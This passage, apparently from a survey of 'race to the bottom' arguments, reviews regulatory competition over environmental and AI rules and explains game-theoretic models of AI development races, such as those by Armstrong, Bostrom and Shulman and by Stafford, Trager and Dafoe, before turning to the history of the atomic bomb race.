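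Saleska and Engel suggest that states can race even though companies rarely move because of regulation, since some officials mistakenly believe that companies do. Using studies of where companies locate and Engel's survey of regulators and others who influence state standards, they argue that a substantial minority of states relax their rules to attract industry. These states do so despite a large body of research finding that laxer rules bring little economic benefit. In the example above, they would act as if 60 per cent of the factories might leave when the true figure was 20 per cent. This would be as harmful as a race in which laxer rules did attract industry.

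*Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* surveyed state environmental managers and found them sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the enforcement record, because a regulator who was only weighing costs against benefits would also be sensitive to effects on industry.

### Competition over AI rules

Writers on AI borrowed the phrase "race to the bottom" and often changed its meaning. Zwetsloot's (2018) reading list on AI and international security includes economic models of races alongside work on arms races. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites studies of trade competition over labour and pollution standards along with models of AI development races. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a race to the bottom is a rush to deploy, in which each competitor releases a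 risky technology early for fear that a rival will get the benefits of going first. Such a rush can happen without any company relocating or any government changing a rule.

Kahler's kind of race could also happen in AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) suggests that developers may move to places with more favourable rules, while regulators copy other blocs that seem more successful. How easily developers could escape a rule would depend on what it covered. If a country regulates how companies train models, a company may be able to train its next model elsewhere. If it regulates the models on sale there, foreign sellers must also comply or give up their customers in that country. A large market can therefore regulate AI products with less fear of losing developers than a small country that regulates training.

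But a government may loosen its rules to help companies that don't intend to leave. Williams calls regulation that favours domestic companies over foreign ones "strategic trade". A government that fears a rival's lead in AI has this motive even if none of its developers can move. Its choice then resembles the one in RAND's two-country model, where each country decides whether to accelerate. Kahler's condition about mobile companies no longer matters. Much of the evidence against races to the bottom concerns whether companies move, so it has little bearing on this form of competition.

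It is harder to tell whether competition causes deregulation or is only used to justify it. Competition is the cause if the government would have kept the rule without a rival. One sign of this would be the pattern that Konisky and Woods found, in which governments follow their rivals down but not up. Another would be a willingness to accept common limits. A government that wants a safety rule but fears falling behind should welcome such limits if it can check that its rivals comply, while one that dislikes the rule for other reasons will probably refuse them.

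By these criteria, the US withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule is a doubtful case. The rule, issued under President Biden, would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The institute connects the decision to a public commitment to win a race with China. But the rule restricted where companies could sell their chips and did not require them to build AI more carefully. A new administration had also taken office, and it might have dropped the rule even without a rival.

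China's public response did not match the model either, since in a race to the bottom a government is supposed to respond to looser rules abroad by loosening its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. This diplomatic proposal is weak evidence of how strictly China regulates its own developers, and it may have been an attempt to gain influence while the United States was pulling back.

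The US federal government has resisted the states' attempts to regulate AI and left the matter to Congress, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The usual remedy for a race to the bottom is a federal minimum standard, such as those in environmental laws, which states may often exceed. A federal government that blocks state rules without replacing them does the reverse, since it limits how strict states can be without setting a minimum.

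The dispute also suggests that competition for AI companies has not kept every state from regulating them. If all the states had been racing to attract developers, the federal government would have had few state rules to oppose. Rivalry with China could still be a reason to override the states, but then the pressure to deregulate would come from competition between countries, while the states were adding rules. Industry lobbying or a general dislike of regulation could lead to the same federal policy.

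Bueno de Mesquita finds that AI companies may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. The basic model, by contrast, assumes that companies want looser rules. A company with this motive for supporting regulation should prefer a rule that binds all its competitors to one that binds it alone. It might therefore oppose a state law that left foreign rivals free but support the same requirements in an international agreement.

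Because many AI rules are new or still under discussion, competition may do more to prevent strict rules than to get them repealed. The title of Porter's article on trade and pollution, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites, refers to countries "stuck at the bottom". The northern states that hesitated over child labour were in a similar position. This effect will be harder to measure in AI than the one Konisky and Woods measured in mining, because researchers can count how often a state enforces a law but not how many laws its legislators decided against proposing.

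## Racing to the precipice: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

AI developers still decide how careful to be, even where no government loosens a rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of that decision. The teams in it have a fixed ability and choose only how many precautions to take, unlike the firms in Hörner's model.

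### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the earlier two-player example, the outcome is worth 1 to a team if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

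Going from no precautions to complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 0.5, the weakest possible team can drop its precautions and beat a team that has the highest capability and is fully careful. If *µ* is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, and suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. They solve the model for three cases: with no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own; with private information, each team knows only its own capability; and with public information, every team knows every team's capability.

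### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what money and people they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. In the model, since all the teams are equally ignorant, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This helps if the team would otherwise have lost by less than *ε*, which happens with probability *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*µ*. The cut hurts if the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now less likely to work. This happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

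In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same however many rivals a team has.

With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. This is a race to the bottom, because all five teams have cut safety equally and each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but each team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all had chosen complete safety.

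### When teams know their own capability

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, weighs the same gain and loss, but its chance of winning now depends on *x*. Its equilibrium safety is *x*/*k*, capped at 1, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because skipping them is their best hope of winning, and their carelessness will probably never matter, since they will probably lose.

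Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. A team's capability is never more than *µ*, and *k* is never less than *en*, so no team chooses a safety level higher than *µ*/(*en*), the level it would have chosen with no information. A strong team knows that weaker rivals have cut their precautions to catch up, and it has to give up some of its own to stay ahead.

### When teams know everyone's capability

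With public information, the result depends on *Δ*, the gap in capability between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader's safety is any higher, the second team will undercut it.

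For example, suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of at most 0.2. It can get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so the leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would be completely safe. If the top two teams were exactly level, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain.

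In this model, a competitor needs a lead of at least *e* before it can be careful. The more its rival hates losing, the larger that lead must be.

### The risk of disaster

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster in each case.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster if capability matters little | Chance of disaster if capability matters more |
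|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), for *µ* below *en* | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)*k*], for *µ* below *k* | *k*ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], for *µ* below *e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |

With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
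|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Lower enmity and fewer teams make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of knowledge more surprising. Two bitter rivals who know neither their own capability nor each other's take every precaution. If they learn both, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 42 per cent, even though the technology and the rivals are the same.

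In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to cut corners. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose one safety level for every situation, including those where it is far ahead and has no need to take risks. If it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it can take risks when they are most likely to change who wins.

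If capability matters a lot, public information is usually more dangerous than private information. With private information, a careless team wins only if all the teams are weak, but with public information one can win whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however capable they are. As *µ* grows, the risk therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ with private information but only to 1/*µ* with public information. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public information.

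### Two exceptions

Public information can be safer than private information if capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. With private information, most teams' capability is small compared with what they could gain by cutting corners, and each has to guard against a rival whose capability it doesn't know. With public information, a team that knows it is behind and doesn't much mind losing may let the leader win. By the model's formulas, public information is safer for two teams at this level of enmity until *µ* reaches about 1.7.

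The other exception is that extra teams reduce the risk when information is private and *µ* is high, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With public information, the same change raises it from 10 per cent to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone.

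Armstrong and colleagues were cautious about drawing policy from the model. They thought outsiders could do little about what teams know, beyond perhaps encouraging sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy elsewhere. They also warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. They were more hopeful about lowering enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and agreed aims, and about reducing the number of teams through mergers. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

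The main developers now know something about each other's capabilities, because public tests compare their released models within days and buyers can try the products themselves. Much of their unreleased work remains private, so today's race falls somewhere between the private and public cases, where the model supports no simple advice about secrecy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the precipice* in the journal *AI & Society* (2016), they added to the abstract that the results would point to ways of making AI safer if they persisted in more realistic models. The percentages in the tables are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI and several of the model's simplifications have large effects.

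The model has one winner, and each team's outcome depends on who it is. Where the runner-up can still profit, as an AI company can, *e* is lower. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and public information, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the chance of disaster from 42 per cent to 5 per cent. States that expect the winner to dominate the loser militarily would have an *e* near 1.

Going first is not always an advantage, either. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. If going first brings an advantage, competition can make firms deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But firms may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience without taking the risk itself. In the 2013 model, a team learns nothing useful from watching a rival go first, because the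 winner's attempt determines the outcome for everyone.

In the model, every precaution also slows development, always by the same amount. In practice, some precautions cause little delay or even help a company compete. A test that catches a fault early can save months of work, and some customers will pay for safety, as car buyers pay for airbags. Competition could therefore raise safety up to a point, but the model would still apply to precautions that cost more than they bring in. These probably include many precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers give a company little credit for preventing something that has never happened.

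The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Relaxing this assumption can raise the overall risk, even though it makes the technology itself less dangerous. Suppose that such a team causes a disaster only half the time, and take the two bitter rivals with no information and *µ* = 2. Cutting a precaution now adds half as much risk as before but helps a team win just as much. The equilibrium moves from complete safety to no precautions at all, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent.

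Finally, each team in the model chooses only once. A real developer may become more careful as its system becomes more alarming, or less careful after a rival's release. It may also make a promise and see whether others keep theirs. Developers need to see each other's progress to tell who has broken an agreement, and a model with a single choice can't capture this use of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds over time and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

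The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also can't choose to build nothing. Roussel and colleagues, whose model lets two countries pause, describe four kinds of outcome. Two match the findings of Armstrong and colleagues. In one, both sides are safe, and in the other, both race because they fear a rival's lead more than a catastrophe. The remaining two appear only in the newer model. In one situation it covers, both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will race on while it waits.

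### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep the rest of the model for two states but add luck, in an amount that depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. The chance that a state wins is

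1/[1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)].

If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever the scores. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5 and 88 per cent if it is 10. In the limit as *m* grows, the state with the higher score always wins, and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. A state has little reason to cut corners if doing so hardly improves its chance of winning, and when *m* is close to 0 both states take every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. Rivals may therefore take precautions for years and then abandon them near the end of the race.

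Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In a simulation with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public information is riskier when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Under public information, the danger comes from rivals that are nearly equal in capability. When *m* is high, a small cut in safety greatly improves a rival's chance of winning. As *m* falls, luck plays a larger part and such cuts help much less, so these rivals quickly become more careful. Under private information, the winner and the loser usually differ more in capability, so a little luck hardly changes who wins and safety improves more slowly.

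Between bitter rivals, then, making capabilities public is dangerous if the race is decisive but helpful if it is not, which overturns the idea that it is generally dangerous. The size of the effect also varies. For the values in the simulation, the 2013 formulas, which leave out luck, give almost the same risk for private and public information, about 49 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm one of the earlier results, that states which don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states which do.

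Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrate the argument with four Cold War cases, which differ in whether capabilities were public and in how far apart the rivals were or thought they were.

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | States in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

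In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans, who could not see how many missiles he had, would think they were beaten. The US Air Force expected him to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true capabilities.

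The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its lead over the United States by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The lead was small, and the United States hurried its own programme, failing to launch a satellite in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. It kept them secret and set off no race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but were plainly far behind, chose not to.

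These cases show that states respond to what they know about their rivals, but they are weak evidence about precautions. The risk in the missile race was mainly the build-up of weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was less risky overall than other technology races. South Africa's neighbours may also have had other reasons for not building a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the model, so they might not have included a case that contradicted it.

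Knowing how capable a rival is also differs from having the rival's knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that immediately publish every finding about capabilities. No company can gain a lead by hurrying, and each bears the full danger that its research creates, because its findings make every company's system more powerful. In the model, the companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. But the result shows that a warning against revealing capabilities does not automatically apply to sharing research.

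### When the loser can cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. This makes sense if the first powerful AI settles everything, but a race may involve many dangerous tests along the way, and a follower's test can go wrong as easily as a leader's. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the two sides' choices:

overall safety = *γ* × the winner's safety + (1 − *γ*) × the loser's safety.

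If *γ* is 1, only the winner matters, as in the 2013 model. If it is 0.5, both sides matter equally.

The more the loser matters, the more dangerous the race is, whatever the states know about each other. In the no-information case without luck, the equilibrium safety becomes

*s* = *µ*[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*), or 1 if that is more than 1.

With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the two rivals are completely safe if only the winner's precautions count. If both sides' precautions count equally, *s* falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

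Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but still bears the full burden of taking them, so it takes fewer. Where states know their capabilities, weaker states tend to take fewer precautions than stronger ones. The loser is usually the weaker side, so giving the loser more weight lowers the average level of precaution further.

This overturns the 2013 model's most reassuring results, in which the chance of disaster is zero. It also means that a safe leader is not enough to prevent disaster. Even if American companies won comfortably and took every precaution, a desperate follower in China or elsewhere could still cause one, as could a desperate American follower if Chinese companies won. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements to share technology with followers, or to pay them, so that those with little chance of winning have no reason to race.

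High decisiveness and a dangerous loser each make the other more harmful. In simulations with public information and *µ* = 0.72, a race with both features can reach maximum danger even when enmity is low. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can arise because states are old rivals or because the technology may give the winner so much power that any rival would be a threat. Friendly relations therefore might not keep enmity low if AI proved powerful enough.

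The two sides may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind one less than democracies do, as studies of military casualties imply. A democracy would then take fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it would have to keep up with a less careful rival. The model doesn't establish whether China's government does mind an AI disaster less.

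### Many firms or a few

In the 2013 model, extra competitors can reduce the risk when information is private and capability matters a lot. Each new team brings its own capability, so with more teams, the best one is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams take more precautions. But real AI developers compete for the same chips, researchers and investors, so a new company may leave less for the rest.

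*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Whether extra teams help, as they can in the 2013 model, therefore depends on where their capability comes from, and splitting an existing industry into more firms doesn't provide it.

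Gan reaches a similar conclusion in a model where labs divide their computing power between research and other uses. Each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If every new lab adds a danger of its own, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, beyond which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that doom is worth −100 to every firm, and that the chance of doom is 60 per cent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 to a firm. If a rival builds it, the firm faces the same chance of doom but gains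 nothing if doom is avoided, which is worth −60. The firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

The 2013 model can't produce this result, because in it somebody always builds the AI and disaster is the worst that can happen. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a company's decision to race is poor evidence that it thinks AGI is worth having. The Harris School of Public Policy connects this to AI executives who warn about the dangers of their technology while spending billions on it. Their warnings may be sincere despite the spending. But a company that exaggerated the danger to make its products seem powerful would behave the same way, so this behaviour can't confirm Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

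The number of firms also determines whether giving them more resources is dangerous. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical number of firms, they also make doom more likely when AGI arrives. Below that number they make doom less likely, because firms that expect to gain from AGI use some of the extra resources to protect that gain. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety.

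A firm may also make the race safer by credibly committing to go more slowly. In the model, its rivals then slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A government could do something similar with its own cautious AGI project, which would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to take more care. Both ideas depend on rivals believing the commitment, and a company that has promised to be careful can still change its mind when a competitor gets ahead.

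## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race between states, and the atomic bomb

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose once, but states race for years and can change course as they go. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, gave the classic mathematical account of how an arms race develops over time, published after his death in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). If *x* and *y* are two states' stocks of arms, they change at these rates:

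d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Each state arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each reacts. The burden of its existing arms slows it down by an amount that depends on *m* and *n*. Grievances, *g* and *h*, make a state arm even against an unarmed rival.

The race stabilizes if *mn* is greater than *ab*, meaning that the burden of arms outweighs the states' reactions to each other. Suppose that *m* and *n* are 1, *a* and *b* are 0.5, and both grievances are 10. Each state's stock of arms settles at 20, where 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If *a* and *b* rise to 1.2, both stocks grow without limit. Milder grievances lower the level where a stable race settles, but they can't make an unstable race stable.

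Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Early studies, including his own, found that rapid arming and war tended to go together. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, later research found this link only for some arms races. A 1997 study found that most arms races made conflict more likely, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals did not.

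Richardson's equations leave out discovery and accidents, which both matter in a race for a new technology. His states stockpile weapons they already know how to make, so they have nothing to discover and no reason to wait until they understand a weapon better. Research on a new technology can itself cause a disaster, and states have more control over that risk than over whether a war breaks out.

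### Waiting or deploying

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds both features. The dangers it covers include crises that escalate by accident and weapons that spread out of control. For example, an AI system that analyses intelligence might wrongly conclude that an attack is coming and recommend striking first. Such errors are most likely soon after a new capability arrives, so a state that waits can avoid many of them.

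The model has two states, each at one of three levels of knowledge. At the end of every period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up. A state at the top has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A state below the top can wait or deploy what it has. At the middle level, it can deploy either a stronger version at the limit of its knowledge or a weaker one that it understands better. At the bottom level, it has only the weaker version, which it doesn't yet understand well.

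The table shows the possible outcomes when a state deploys each version. The numbers follow one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, in which a state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up in each period. The table uses the middle of the illustration's range for how well the weaker version works.

| State's knowledge and choice | State wins | Nothing happens | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle level, stronger version | 14% | 75% | 11% |
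| Middle level, weaker version | 12% | 87% | 1% |
| Bottom level, weaker version | 2% | 87% | 11% |

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the order is random if the versions are equally strong. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt produces neither a win nor a disaster, since either one ends the game.

A state gets 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. These are the payoffs from the two-player example at the start, with 1 subtracted from each. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If neither state ever wins, each gets a payoff between 0 and −*e*.

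Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same plan. Until one state masters the technology, the plan sets out what a state does when ahead, behind or level. If there are several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

A simple condition determines whether two level states will both wait. If they do, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects −*e*/2. A state that tries the weaker version gains *e*/2 if it wins and loses 1 − *e*/2 if it causes a disaster. With probabilities *w* of winning and *d* of disaster, both states wait if

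*e*(*w* + *d*) ≤ 2*d*.

With the numbers in the table, enmity must be no higher than 0.02/0.13, or about 0.15. Below that level, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

### When a close race is safer

A follower that expects to lose has less to fear from a disaster than a leader does. With the numbers above, deploying gives it a 2 per cent chance of winning, which is better than losing by *e*, and an 11 per cent chance of disaster, which is worse than losing by only 1 − *e*. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.02*e* is greater than 0.11(1 − *e*), so enmity has to be above 0.85. In the full model, where the follower might catch up and the leader might have an accident, the threshold is about 0.86.

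If the follower catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version that it understands better, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster instead of 11 per cent. The next table shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster when one state starts ahead and when both start at the middle level.

| Enmity | One state ahead | States level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | Both wait until the technology is safe |
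| 0.17 | 3.6% | 7.2% | Both wait unless the follower catches up |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 7.2% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the follower waits |
| 0.9 | 44% | 7.2% | The follower gambles |

A gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.17, the leader is close enough to mastering the technology that it can wait, and the danger begins only if it loses its lead. At an enmity of 0.9, the follower's risk-taking makes disaster six times as likely as in an even race.

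A follower whose version hardly ever works has less reason to gamble. If its chance of winning were 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, then under the simple calculation it would gamble only if enmity were above about 0.96. Stafford and colleagues compare the contest to a running race in which cutting a corner risks disqualification. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind have given up. The concern is a runner who is losing but still close enough to win by cutting a corner.

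This differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public-information case, in which two evenly matched teams take no precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait until they know more, and a state that is behind can compete more safely by catching up.

The leader may also respond to a reckless follower by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. That motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that caused it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold. They also find that a race among three states can be safer with two leaders and one follower than with a three-way tie or a single leader.

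Stafford and colleagues warn other countries against concluding from the model that they should help a dangerous follower catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. A follower with no hope of winning that receives help becomes capable of competing before it catches up, and may then start to gamble. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, or to discourage both sides from deploying the technology.

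### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology is safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take risks because somebody else will bear the harm.

Stafford and colleagues use another set of numbers to show how risk compensation can affect the chance of disaster. The left-hand column below gives the chance of disaster when a state deploys the strongest version it can build. The other columns give the chance that a race between a leader and a follower ends in disaster.

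| Risk of the strongest version | Whole race, *e* = 0.3 | Whole race, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, cutting the risk of the strongest version from 25 to 16 per cent raises the total risk from 3.7 to 17 per cent. When the strongest version's risk is 25 per cent, neither state will deploy it. At 18 per cent, they deploy it if they are level. At 16 per cent, the leader and the follower both immediately deploy the strongest version they have. They can't become any more reckless than that, so further improvements in safety reduce the total risk.

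Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are willing to use a more dangerous technology. In the table, raising the technology's safety above 25 per cent helps if enmity is 0.6 but does harm at first if enmity is 0.3. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between rivals who are on fairly good terms.

Higher enmity never lowers the total risk in the best-case equilibrium. It only makes losing worse, which gives both states more reason to deploy early, and doesn't change how likely each version is to cause a disaster. Sometimes higher enmity has no effect on the total risk, as in the last two rows, because both states are already taking as much risk as they can.

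Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance in weapons technology until they can offer a large one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. Making these weapons somewhat more reliable might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained. Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers could work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over a more powerful one.

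The effect in the table is large partly because of how the model is built. The two states follow the same plan and have only a few versions to choose from, so a tiny improvement can make both switch at once. They also know exactly how dangerous each version is. Governments that disagreed about the risks of an AI system, or didn't notice that it had become safer, would respond more gradually or not at all. Withholding safety research also has a downside if a rival will deploy the system anyway.

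### The race for the atomic bomb

Stafford and colleagues open their paper with the atomic bomb, which has also been the model for proposals that a state build advanced AI. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 29 April 1939, the day the *New York Times* reported that fission might cause huge explosions, German officials met secretly to discuss the subject. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium.

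The warning did not immediately start a race. Ord describes how a badly run committee oversaw the American programme for years, and how its chairman filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The Americans committed themselves fully only after a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask what had happened. They were motivated both by fear of Germany and by evidence that a bomb would work. They spent $1.8 billion over the next three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three.

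Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb at about the time the United States committed to building one. In 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale programme because it would have taken too long to affect the war and needed labour and materials that they wanted for other weapons. Ord finds that the German team probably never considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle. In the model, a weak follower gives up because it can see the leader's progress, but Germany made its decision knowing little about the American project.

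The Americans didn't know that Germany had given up, and they kept racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why the United States put development before safety. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

The fear was mistaken but reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and an early start, and even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first could justify great haste. But a model in which each state can see the other's knowledge can't explain that haste. If the Americans had known the truth in 1942, they would have been in the position of a leader whose follower had dropped out, and in Stafford and colleagues' model such a leader waits until it has mastered the technology.

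### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The project's most famous safety question came up at Berkeley in 1942, when Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough heat to start others, the fire might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, while the physicist Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Bethe recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, which appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

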